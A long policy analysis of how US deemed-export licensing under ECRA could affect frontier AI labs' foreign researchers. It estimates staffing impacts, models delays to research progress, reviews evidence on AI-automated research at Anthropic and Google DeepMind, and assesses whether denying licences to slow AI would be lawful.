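Visa records better indicate who export law covers, because anyone working on an H-1B is a foreign person. Before an employer can petition for an H-1B, the Labor Department must certify an application, and Business Today (2026) reports counts of these certified applications. Between January and March 2026, Anthropic had 59 certified, up from 10 a year earlier, and OpenAI had 63, up from 20. Google's total fell by 64% and Meta's by 3%.

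These applications are a poor way to count people. Munis (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn't flinch at Trump's $100,000 H-1B visa fee* that they can cover promotions and transfers as well as new recruits. One application can also cover several jobs. The Department of Labor's *LCA (H-1B, H-1B1, and E-3) Temporary Specialty Occupations Program* shows 75,488 certified applications for 163,306 positions in the last quarter of 2025. An employer may also never hire the person it had in mind.

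Meta and Google sponsor many more H-1B workers than the specialist labs do. The National Foundation for American Policy's *AI and H-1B Visas* (2026) counts 1,555 approved petitions for new H-1B employment at Meta in the 2025 fiscal year and 1,050 at Google. Most of these workers don't build frontier models. In the first three quarters of that year, research scientists accounted for 295 of Meta's applications (about 17%) and 179 of Google's (about 4%). The figures don't separate Google DeepMind from the rest of Google.

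Ellis' *X.AI LLC* (2026) lists 36 H-1B applications by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2025. This commercial tabulation also gives xAI only 52 employees, so its figures deserve little weight.

Anthropic is the only one of these labs for which the public can compare visas with headcount. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the immigration service approved 219 H-1B beneficiaries for the company between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years. *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites the company's prospectus for a headcount of about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. If all 219 still worked there on visas, they would be about 4% of the staff.

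The true share of foreign persons could be higher or lower. Some of the 219 have presumably left or received green cards. But the count omits people on other visas, including the O-1 for "extraordinary ability", and recent graduates working on their student visas. The 5,300 also covers the whole company, including sales staff and offices abroad. If half of the 5,300 were technical staff and that half included all 219, the share would be about 8%.

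Anthropic's prospectus gives no number of employees at risk from immigration or visa actions, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026) notes. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*, quotes the company's warning that tighter immigration rules could hurt recruitment. The company also told investors that its political positions might expose it to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel".

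### An illustration with 1,000 technical staff

The following estimate is for a hypothetical lab with 1,000 technical staff, all working in the United States. It assumes that export controls cover unpublished training code and methods, with no exemption for employees.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Born or educated abroad | 500 | 600 | 700 |
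| Still foreign persons | 100 | 240 | 420 |
| Work with controlled code or methods | 50 | 170 | 340 |
| Need a licence under a worldwide control | 50 | 170 | 340 |
| Need a licence under a China-only control | 15 | 75 | 200 |

The second row is the best supported. Its upper figure is CSET's 70%, and MacroPolo's data for 2022 imply 63%. The low figure is included in case Americans make up a larger share of lab staff than of the published authors in these samples.

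The next step subtracts naturalised citizens, green-card holders and the few people with refugee status or asylum. Nobody has published what share of a frontier lab's foreign-origin staff these groups make up, so the table assumes 80% in the low case, 60% in the middle case and 40% in the high case. This guess affects the result more than any other. At 80%, the middle-case lab would need about 85 licences under a worldwide control instead of 170.

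Some of the remaining foreign persons build customer products or do other work that doesn't involve the controlled material. The table uses assumed shares of 50%, 70% and 80% for those who do work with it. These shares would be far smaller if BIS controlled only the raw weights. At the 6% used in the earlier example of 100 researchers, the middle lab would need about 14 licences worldwide and six for Chinese nationals.

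A worldwide control would cover foreign persons of every nationality. For a China-only control, the table uses assumed shares of 30%, 45% and 60% for Chinese nationals within that group. About a third of the foreign-origin researchers in CSET's data came from China, as did about 60% of those in MacroPolo's 2022 data. The figures for a control that exempted close allies but covered China and India would fall between those in the two bottom rows.

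Anthropic's visa figures suggest that the company is closer to the low column than the high one, although its recent jump in applications suggests that it has a growing number of foreign persons. The Economic Innovation Group estimates that H-1B holders make up 4.3% of AI workers in the United States. That figure also omits other visas, and it covers many employers that recruit less internationally than the frontier labs do.

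Five labs like the one in the middle column would file about 850 deemed-export applications under a worldwide control, roughly 70% of the number BIS now decides each year across all industries.

### Green cards as a way out

The number of people who need licences changes as staff get green cards and recruits arrive. Recruits are much more likely to be foreign persons than their senior colleagues. In 2023, about 80% of full-time graduate students in computer and information sciences at US universities were international students, according to the National Foundation for American Policy. Unlike most such statistics, this one groups permanent residents with US citizens, which is almost how the EAR divide people.

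Many of these students hope to settle in the US. CSET cites a finding that about 74% of foreign-born graduates of top American AI doctoral programmes planned to apply for permanent residency or citizenship when they could. Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions in MacroPolo's 2019 sample were still at US institutions six years later. Their immigration status isn't public, but many have probably been in the country long enough to get a green card.

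The wait for a green card depends heavily on country of birth. US law allows about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, including those for workers' families, and generally limits people born in any one country to about 7% of them. Applicants born in India can wait more than a decade and those born in China several years, while people from most other countries wait much less. A French engineer may therefore stop needing a licence soon after joining a lab, while an Indian colleague in the same job may need one for as long as she works there.

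The same person can also count under different countries for the green-card queue and the EAR. A Chinese-born Canadian citizen waits in the Chinese queue for a green card, but BIS treats him as Canadian. He would need no licence under a China-only control, but under a worldwide one he could need a licence for years longer than a colleague born in Toronto.

Employers can shorten the wait somewhat by sponsoring people early. Sponsorship usually begins with a Labor Department application called PERM, in which the employer shows that it couldn't find a qualified U.S. worker for the job. Ellis lists no PERM filings by xAI in 2025. That doesn't prove that xAI's staff aren't getting green cards, because the strongest researchers can often petition for themselves based on extraordinary ability or the national interest. Both routes are still subject to the limit on applicants from each country.

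New green cards would do little for a lab in the first months after BIS imposed a control. They would help more if the control lasted years, unless the president also had the immigration service slow green-card decisions.

A lab can also reduce its need for licences by hiring fewer foreign persons. According to Covington (2024), a law firm, US rules allow an employer to prefer a citizen over an equally qualified foreign person, though discrimination law limits this preference. Hiring fewer foreign persons would hurt a lab that recruits mainly new graduates, because most people graduating from American computer science programmes are foreign persons. A lab that hires experienced researchers could recruit from the large group who were born abroad but already have green cards, and so don't need licences.

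When the Trump administration introduced a $100,000 fee for some new H-1B petitions in September 2025, Amazon, Google and Microsoft filed fewer H-1B applications, but OpenAI and Anthropic filed more. Munis calls the fee "a rounding error" for an AI lab hiring a few hundred elite researchers. A judge struck the fee down in June 2026, and court orders still blocked its collection in late October.

### Why the rule would hit some labs harder

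The rule would barely slow a lab staffed mostly by citizens and green-card holders. Suppose 950 of its 1,000 technical staff needed no licence, and 35 of the other 50 worked with controlled code. Even if BIS refused all 35 applications, the lab could move those people to other projects and divide their tasks among their colleagues. The loss would be serious only if some of the 35 were hard to replace, which can't be determined from a headcount.

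The same control could stop a third of a rival's technical staff from doing their normal work. The low and high columns of the table show this difference, which could arise between two labs whose research is equally advanced. The less affected lab would gain ground and could also recruit foreign-born researchers with green cards from its competitor. A government that wanted to slow the whole frontier would mainly change which lab was ahead.

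xAI might have an unusual advantage. Its parent, SpaceX, already works under strict rules on defence and space technology, and presumably has many engineers who need no licence. The two companies keep their staff apart because of those rules, but SpaceX workers may get access to xAI's internal tools, according to Briefly's *XAI shares Q&A with staff on what they can expect*. xAI could therefore borrow engineers from SpaceX more easily than most labs could find replacements, although a rocket engineer is not an obvious substitute for someone who trains language models.

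Google DeepMind does much of its research in London. A worldwide control would require a licence to send controlled technology there from California, even if every recipient was British. These exports don't appear in the table, which counts only staff in the United States. A China-only control would affect DeepMind much less, because in London it would apply only to Chinese nationals. Some technology that DeepMind develops in Britain may be outside the EAR.

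Outsiders can only guess at most of these differences. But the government has the visa records of each lab's foreign employees, so officials could work out in advance which lab a control would hurt most.

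## How much would licence denials slow a lab?

If BIS controlled training code and refused licences to a lab's foreign researchers for six months, the lab would probably lose a few weeks of progress. It would still have most of its researchers, all of its chips, and AI systems that do a growing share of the work. The delay could be much longer if the lab lost the only people who knew how to do something essential, and outsiders can't easily predict whether that would happen.

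### How denials would slow the work

Suppose an Indian citizen on a work visa maintains the part of the training code that restarts a large run after a chip fails. Without a licence, she can't read that code, and her colleagues can't describe a failure to her in useful detail. If two colleagues who don't need licences know the code well, the lab loses a few days while they take over. If she wrote most of it and documented little, her colleagues may need weeks to understand it, and a failed run could leave thousands of chips idle in the meantime.

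The rule restricts what the lab reveals to her, but not what she tells American colleagues. She could still explain the code as she remembers it, which would make the handover easier than if she had left for a competitor. Her help would become less useful as her colleagues changed the code, because they couldn't show her the new version.

A denial could also cut researchers off from the lab's unreleased models, which they use to write code and run experiments. Simulations of a different policy give some idea of how much the newest models matter. Amodei has proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own research. Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated such a wait in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. In their simulations, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence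 by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. Gould and Bostock consider these delays short. They explain that researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

Under a licence rule, citizens and green-card holders would keep access to the newest model, so a restriction of the same length should have a smaller effect than in these simulations. But denials could last much longer than 60 days. BIS's legal case is weakest for restrictions on using a model, because typing prompts into one may not count as a release of anything.

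Splitting the work into compartments would slow even the people who need no licence. The lab would have to divide its code, chat channels and meetings, and an American engineer who used to put a question to the nearest colleague would first have to check who was allowed to hear it. An AI agent that can read the whole codebase might quote controlled code to a foreign colleague who asks it something harmless, so the lab would also have to limit what each agent could read according to who was using it. Much of this slowdown would occur even if few researchers lacked a licence they needed, because a lab with 20 such researchers would need nearly the same system as a lab with 200.

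Uncertainty would also slow hiring. Waits at chip companies in 2018 and 2019 suggest that a lab that can't predict BIS's decision may hold a post open for months. The recruit may take a job in another country. Rozenshtein expects a control on weights would eventually make it "very difficult" for frontier labs to secure foreign talent. Slower hiring would matter little in the first six months, because few of a lab's results in that period depend on people who haven't started yet.

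### How a lab would make up the loss

A lab's quickest remedy for licence denials is to swap the affected researchers with colleagues who need no licence. The hypothetical lab in the middle column of the staff estimate has 1,000 technical staff, including 170 foreign persons who work with controlled code or methods. Another 760 need no licence, and about 230 of them don't do controlled work, if the split between controlled and other work is the same as for foreign staff. If all 170 were denied licences, the lab could in principle fill their positions from that group and give the foreign researchers the work their replacements had left.

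The swap would still slow the lab somewhat, because an engineer who builds customer products can't immediately design a training run. In the high column, the lab would also have only about 116 people to fill 340 gaps, so it would have to hire more than 200 researchers or do without them.

Hiring replacements takes longer. Recruits need time to learn a lab's code, and if BIS denied licences at every lab, they would all compete for the same experienced citizens and green-card holders. The leading labs can at least afford the salaries. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November 2026 stock-market listing, as Ortutay reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

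A lab can also give its remaining researchers more computing power, so that they can test more ideas and needn't choose among them so carefully. This makes up for lost staff only if the lab gets more chips than it had planned to buy. In the first few months, it might have to take the extra chips from elsewhere in the company, such as those used to serve customers.

### How much of the research AI does

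AI agents are the newest substitute for missing staff. An agent has no nationality, so a lab doesn't need a deemed-export licence to let one read controlled code.

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By September the share was above 90%, according to a securities filing covered in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). People still have to decide what the code should do and check that it does it, so these figures don't mean that Anthropic could manage with a tenth of its engineers.

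Anthropic has also published a broader measure of AI's part in its research and development, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of the work fully autonomously.

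The figure could easily be inflated, because the company used its own product to grade that product. But even if the true figure is half as high, AI's role has grown very quickly since February. Choosing what to try next is a harder test than writing code, and Claude has improved at that too. *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, in The Next Web, describes an internal experiment that used difficult moments from real research sessions. Claude matched a human researcher's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

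The best outside evidence comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems and had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

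METR's estimate is very uncertain. METR put the speed-up at 2 but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3, and its benchmark analysis gave 1.4 when it included other developers' models. As METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges, readers can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

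Google DeepMind was more cautious, reporting in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI can help a great deal in this way while people still direct nearly all the work, so the two statements can be reconciled.

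Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warned in January 2026 that there was too little evidence to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that almost all of it came from patchy, voluntary disclosures. The later figures are better, but they cover only two labs, which chose what to publish. For now, AI seems to increase what each researcher can do more than it replaces researchers. A foreign researcher who directs twenty agents may therefore be a bigger loss than she would have been in 2024, unless a colleague can take over the agents.

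### An illustration

A simple formula shows roughly how much a loss of staff might matter. It is an illustration with assumed numbers, and it uses a form that economists often apply to production, known as Cobb-Douglas. Suppose a lab's pace of progress is proportional to

L^a × C^(1−a)

where L is its research staff, C is its computing power and a is the weight of labour, between 0 and 1. If a is 0.3, progress depends mainly on computing power. If a is 0.7, it depends mainly on people.

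If a lab loses staff but keeps its chips, its new pace, as a fraction of the old, is the remaining share of staff raised to the power a. With 20% of the staff gone and a = 0.3, that is 0.8^0.3, or about 0.935, a cut of about 6.5%. If the denials last six months (about 182 days), the lab ends up about 12 days behind where it would otherwise have been.

| Research staff lost | Weight of labour (a) | Cut in pace | Progress lost over six months |
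|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3 | 6% | 12 days |
| 20% | 0.7 | 14% | 26 days |
| 40% | 0.3 | 14% | 26 days |
| 40% | 0.7 | 30% | 55 days |

The two levels of staff loss are close to the middle and high cases in the staff estimate, assuming BIS refuses every licence and the lab reassigns nobody. The table is pessimistic for the lab in these assumptions.

The two values of a are guesses meant to cover a wide range. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. This suggests that ideas and labour, human or AI, still matter a good deal, but it doesn't show which value is closer to the truth.

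A calculation by the AI Futures Project does not either. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's findings that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They point out that this is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. In the formula above, with computing power held constant, that speed-up would require staff to become nearly six times as productive if a is 0.3, and a little over twice as productive if a is 0.7.

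The value of a matters most when a lab tries to replace lost staff with computing power. If a is 0.3, a lab that has lost 20% of its staff can restore its old pace with about 10% more computing power, which a rich company might well be able to buy. If a is 0.7, it needs 68% more. After a 40% loss, the lab would need 24% more computing power if a is 0.3, and over three times its original amount if a is 0.7.

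AI labour could also shrink the delay, depending on how the lab uses it. If agents do as much work as the entire human staff and can carry on without them, losing 20% of the staff removes only 10% of the labour, and with a = 0.3 the lab falls 6 days behind instead of 12. But if AI doubles what each researcher gets done, losing 20% of the researchers still removes 20% of the labour, and the delay stays at 12 days. The evidence from Anthropic and Google DeepMind fits the second case better, though the share of work that Claude leads is rising fast enough that this could change within a year.

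### A few people who matter most

The formula's biggest omission is that some researchers are much harder to replace than others. Suppose three foreign persons at a lab of 1,000 are the only people who fully understand why its largest training runs become unstable. If all three are shut out, the formula gives a loss of about nine hours over six months, even with a = 0.7. But the actual delay would be three weeks if a run then failed and their colleagues took that long to find the fault.

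The table could also overstate the average effect of denials. Foreign persons are more common among recruits than among senior staff, so a lab might lose 20% of its researchers but a smaller share of its experience. There could still be a small chance of a much larger delay at a lab that depends on one or two people without green cards.

Officials who wanted to cause that larger delay could use licence applications to help decide whom to refuse. An employer has every reason to explain in its application why it needs the person, so BIS could learn from the strongest applications whose absence would hurt the lab most.

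The formula also leaves out the time lost by dividing the lab into compartments, and it assumes that lost progress adds up without compounding. Labs now use their models to help build the next ones, so an early delay could grow, as it did in Gould and Bostock's simulation. Licence denials would affect only part of the staff, but 12 days could still be an underestimate for a lab whose research was speeding itself up in this way.

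### Compared with a six-week delay in training

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making models behave as people intend). According to Ortutay, Amodei said no specific incident or concern had prompted the decision.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's simulation the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although he thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic delayed only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data, and continued its other research. When the run starts, the company can presumably use whatever its researchers have learned in the meantime.

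The smallest delay in the table, 12 days, is four to six times as long as this, but producing it takes six months of denials. Either measure causes a delay of a little under half a day per week of restriction. The comparison is rough, because the formula counts days of ordinary progress and the simulation estimates when dangerous capabilities will arrive. But it suggests that halting one very visible activity, or removing a fifth of the people, slows a lab less than one might expect if the rest of the research continues.

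Anthropic's other new commitment may slow a lab more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research that makes models more capable. If it kept doing this while AI was taking over AI research, Lifland's simulation suggests the wait would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A lab can adopt this rule without taking anyone off their work, and the rule applies to staff of every nationality.

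### Why the field might not slow down

Delaying one lab delays the frontier only until a competitor catches up. If denials delay the leading lab by 55 days and its closest rival is 30 days behind, the rival takes the lead after 30 days, so the frontier is delayed by at most 30 days. The rival might move faster if it recruited the leader's foreign researchers.

If BIS restricted every leading American lab, they would all slow, though those with the fewest foreign persons would slow least. Chinese labs would be unaffected. Lifland argues that the American lead over China is far shorter than the many years of slowdown he thinks safety requires, and that an international agreement is therefore probably necessary.

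Licence denials reduce the number of people who can work on a model, but they don't limit how capable it can be. A US citizen or green-card holder can lawfully start a training run of any size on American chips without asking BIS. The middle lab in the staff estimate would have 760 such people even if BIS refused every application, and they could still train a more capable model than any before it, only somewhat later.

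### Could the rule make frontier AI unprofitable or illegal?

Albergotti expected a far greater effect. He predicted that the June restrictions would make frontier models unprofitable to develop, and potentially illegal. His prediction was conditional on the letter being actual policy that would also apply to other labs, not just retribution for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Commerce soon withdrew the controls, so the effect of lasting, industry-wide controls is still unknown.

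He has a point about illegality if a lab carries on as before, because letting its usual team discuss training code would probably break the law on the first day of a broad control on that code. But once the lab had changed the team, development would be illegal in practice only if no citizen or green-card holder there could do some essential part of it. For that to be common, the foreign share of staff would have to be far higher than the estimates suggest.

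The claim about profit is more persuasive if the rule also covers customers, as the June letter did. Anthropic warned that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (Fortune, 2026). The warning was about releasing models rather than training them, but a lab that can't sell its best models will eventually struggle to pay for new ones.

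The immediate loss in June was smaller than the worldwide shutdown suggested. Labs typically subsidise their most powerful models at first, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). Anthropic had planned to include the new models in paid subscriptions for two weeks and then charge a usage fee on top. The order arrived on the third day, so at first it interrupted a period when the company was bearing much of the cost itself. A ban lasting years would cause a larger loss.

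A rule that covered only staff would cost much less. Suppose the middle lab keeps all 170 foreign researchers on full pay for six months while they do no useful work. At an assumed $1 million a year each, that comes to $85 million, about 0.1% of what Anthropic raised in its listing. The lab could lose more if it fell behind a competitor and lost customers to it, but that risk is much smaller if every lab faces the same rule.

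### Other proposals for slowing AI

Albergotti described a possible side effect of the order and did not recommend it as a way to slow AI. The officials behind the order seem to have had other aims. A source quoted in his follow-up article, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026), said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

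The debate between Amodei and the AI Futures Project in late 2026 centred on measures other than deemed-export licensing, though some people may support such licensing as a deliberate way to slow labs. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety, though he rejects a complete pause. The AI Futures Project wants a longer slowdown. In July it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

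Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He also favours caps on the computing power labs can use for AI research. A cap limits C directly in the formula above, and a lab can't avoid it by replacing foreign researchers with citizens, whereas a lab that lost researchers to licence denials could still buy more chips.

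## Could the government lawfully deny licences in order to slow AI?

Denying licences to slow AI would probably be unlawful if officials admitted that was the reason. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) allows controls that counter foreign threats, and it directs the government to preserve American leadership in technology, which a deliberate slowdown would erode. But Congress removed most of the grounds on which a company could sue the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). If BIS gave a believable security reason for each denial, or left the applications undecided, a lab would struggle to stop it.

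### What ECRA allows controls to be for

Under ECRA's statement of policy (50 U.S.C. § 4811), the government may use export controls "only to the extent necessary" either to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security, or to significantly further US foreign policy or fulfil international obligations. It must first fully consider the effect on the American economy.

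Later paragraphs list more specific aims, such as preventing the use of items in weapons programmes and terrorism, preserving US military superiority and strengthening the defence industry. Under paragraph 3, national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science and technology. Officials must continually evaluate how controls affect that leadership and apply what they learn "to avoid negatively affecting" it.

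Section 4812 requires the president to maintain American technological leadership and to prevent unauthorised technology transfers to foreign persons inside the United States, particularly those from countries that may pose a significant threat. Congress therefore plainly approved of deemed-export controls, but as a way to protect American technological advances. Denying a licence to slow those advances contradicts that purpose.

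Paragraph 11 of section 4811 looks like the provision most useful to a lab challenging a denial. It allows the government to use its ECRA powers "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the ten paragraphs before it. Read literally, this would make nearly every export control unlawful, because one objective is to make it easier for NATO forces to work together, and few restrictions on sales to China do that. A judge would more likely read it as requiring the government to take all the objectives seriously. Even under that reading, denying licences in order to harm American leadership would be very different from accepting some harm to it for the sake of security.

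Officials could reply that foreign policy is a permitted ground for denial, and that the United States now has a policy of slowing AI everywhere. This argument would be much stronger if the country had signed an agreement to limit frontier training, because ECRA expressly covers international obligations. Officials would still have to explain how denying an Indian engineer in San Francisco access to training code carried out the agreement when her American colleagues could keep using the same code.

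### The same denial for different reasons

Suppose BIS has imposed export controls on unpublished training code and refuses a lab a licence to share it with a Chinese citizen on its staff. Whether the refusal is lawful depends largely on BIS's reasons for it.

If BIS denied a licence on the stated ground that the lab was moving too fast, its reason would be what the lab might build, not what the researcher might pass on. That reason would apply equally to a US citizen doing the same job, whose access to the code BIS can't block, which strongly suggests that the reason has nothing to do with exports.

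Refusing a licence because of a genuine fear that the code would reach Chinese military intelligence would almost certainly be lawful. It would still be lawful if officials knew the refusal would slow the lab, and probably even if some of them welcomed that, because ECRA requires them to weigh harm to American industry but doesn't forbid every decision that causes it. The fear would be harder to believe if BIS also refused licences for every Canadian and French researcher at five companies.

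The law is harder to apply if BIS cites diversion as a pretext for slowing AI. In 2019, in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence suggested that officials had contrived it. A lab would naturally cite that case, but the challengers had sued under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets people challenge federal decisions that are arbitrary or badly explained, and ECRA prevents a lab from using most of that law.

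### The missing right to sue

Section 4821, reproduced in U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts the government's work under ECRA's export-control provisions from the parts of the APA that require public notice of new rules and from sections 701 to 706, which provide for judicial review. The Export Administration Act of 1979, an earlier export law, also exempted Commerce from APA review.

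A lab therefore can't use the APA to argue that BIS ignored the evidence, contradicted its earlier decisions or explained its decision poorly. It also can't use the APA to challenge a decision that is "unreasonably delayed". This matters a great deal because BIS could cause a slowdown by never deciding applications. ECRA's licensing section in the U.S. Code requires BIS to handle applications "in an expeditious manner" and tell applicants why it denied a licence. But Congress put the thirty-day target in a non-binding "sense of Congress", and BIS doesn't have to give a reason for leaving an application undecided.

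The exemption does not cover civil penalties, which BIS can impose only after a formal hearing. A lab could in theory show its foreign staff the code without a licence and then contest the penalty. Few general counsels would recommend this, since a wilful violation of ECRA carries up to twenty years in prison.

The government also has a broader defence for trade measures. In March 2025 the State Department declared that all agency efforts to control international trade were a "foreign affairs function" under the APA, which would exempt them from the duty to consult the public. Trade lawyers quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) expected the courts to ultimately decide whether that is correct. BIS hardly needs the declaration, because ECRA already exempts it from that duty.

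Congress kept one check for itself by requiring the president to notify a committee in each house before amending the EAR and to explain the intent and rationale. A rule meant to slow the labs would need a written explanation, which could be awkward. A letter to one company doesn't amend the EAR, so even this requirement doesn't seem to apply.

Judges would be cautious about overturning a denial even without the exemption. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a federal review board could not review the substance of the Navy's decision to deny a worker a security clearance. Refusing a licence for one researcher is not quite the same, but it also requires officials to predict what a particular person might do with secrets, often from intelligence that a court would be reluctant to question.

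### Claims that BIS exceeded its powers

Companies can still bring an *ultra vires* claim, arguing that an agency did something Congress never authorised. These claims succeed far less often than ordinary APA claims, because the company has to show that the agency clearly overstepped its powers, not just that it misread the statute.

The most useful precedent is *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022). Commerce had put a Chinese textile company on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang. The company argued that ECRA did not allow listings for human-rights reasons. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, agreed that ECRA's exemption from ordinary judicial review still allowed an *ultra vires* claim, which alleges that an agency exceeded its legal authority. But it required the company to identify a clear and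 mandatory prohibition that Commerce had violated. The company could not, and it failed to win an injunction. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court took a similarly strict view and compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate last throw in American football.

A lab challenging an openly stated slowdown would have a stronger case than Esquel did. ECRA's purposes include human rights but not slowing American research, and the word "only" in paragraphs 1 and 11 reads like a prohibition. The government would answer that these provisions are statements of general policy, too loose to forbid anything in particular. The lab seems to have the better argument, but the test is so strict that the lab could easily be right about the statute and still lose.

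If BIS relied on section 4817, the emerging-technology provision it used in June 2026, a lab could make the more precise claim that BIS had breached that section's duties to consult the public and consider the effect on American development. The APA exemption doesn't remove those duties, because they come from ECRA itself. The government could argue that it can impose interim controls before consulting. But in the wording that FindLaw reproduces, interim controls cover technology "identified pursuant to" the process that includes the consultation, so the government would have to explain how it could control a technology it hadn't yet identified.

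### Legion LegalTech v. United States

A court might have dealt with some of this in the case that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, filed on 23 June 2026, eleven days after Lutnick's letter. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It depended on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working from Canada. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company told the federal court in Washington that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because it could not regain ground lost to competitors during a suspension.

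Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under both ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main law behind US sanctions, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The complaint also disputed that any existing export classification covered access to models in the cloud, TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which IEEPA forbids the president to restrict. ECRA has no equivalent limit, as Harvard Law Review notes, so this argument would have helped Legion only if the order depended on IEEPA, but Lutnick had cited ECRA.

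The court never ruled on any of these claims. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after the filing, and Legion dropped its suit. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, links the dismissal to the return of international access. A government that loses interest in a control, or doubts that it would win in court, can withdraw the control to prevent a ruling and keep the power to use later.

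A victory for Legion might not have helped a lab's foreign researchers much. Legion's developers were in Canada, so their access involved ordinary exports rather than deemed exports. They also used the model as customers. Legion's strongest argument, that such remote use may not release any technology, does not apply to an engineer who reads the training code.

Anthropic was not a party to the case. When asked about it, the company pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership" in resolving the matter. The company had already sued the Pentagon that year, but it chose to negotiate over the export order. Other labs might well do the same, since suing takes months and they would need BIS's goodwill for every later licence.

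### Plausible or strained?

No court has ruled on the June order, so the best guide to its legality is lawyers' commentary. Rozenshtein found "at least a facially plausible legal framework" and contrasted the order with the Pentagon's legally dubious attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The EAR cover intangible technology, Congress has endorsed deemed exports, and BIS had already used is-informed letters to block chip sales to China.

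The legal memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* predates the order but also partly supports this view. It ranks the EAR among the most promising existing powers for overseeing AI, and says export controls might help the government license the creation of models as well as their spread. But it concludes that the government could not build a comprehensive licensing regime without new legislation.

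The Harvard essay calls it odd to use a provision about military intelligence in a few countries to restrict people from every country, and describes the order's legal backing as "novel and uncertain". Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also calls this use of export law unprecedented.

Rozenshtein and the sceptics disagree less than they seem to. The sceptics mostly object to the restrictions on customers and to the worldwide scope, while Rozenshtein is most confident about weights. Both positions are compatible with a licence requirement for Chinese nationals who handle a frontier model's weights or training code. Neither position supports refusing licences to slow American research, because both sides assume that the government is worried about a foreign power.

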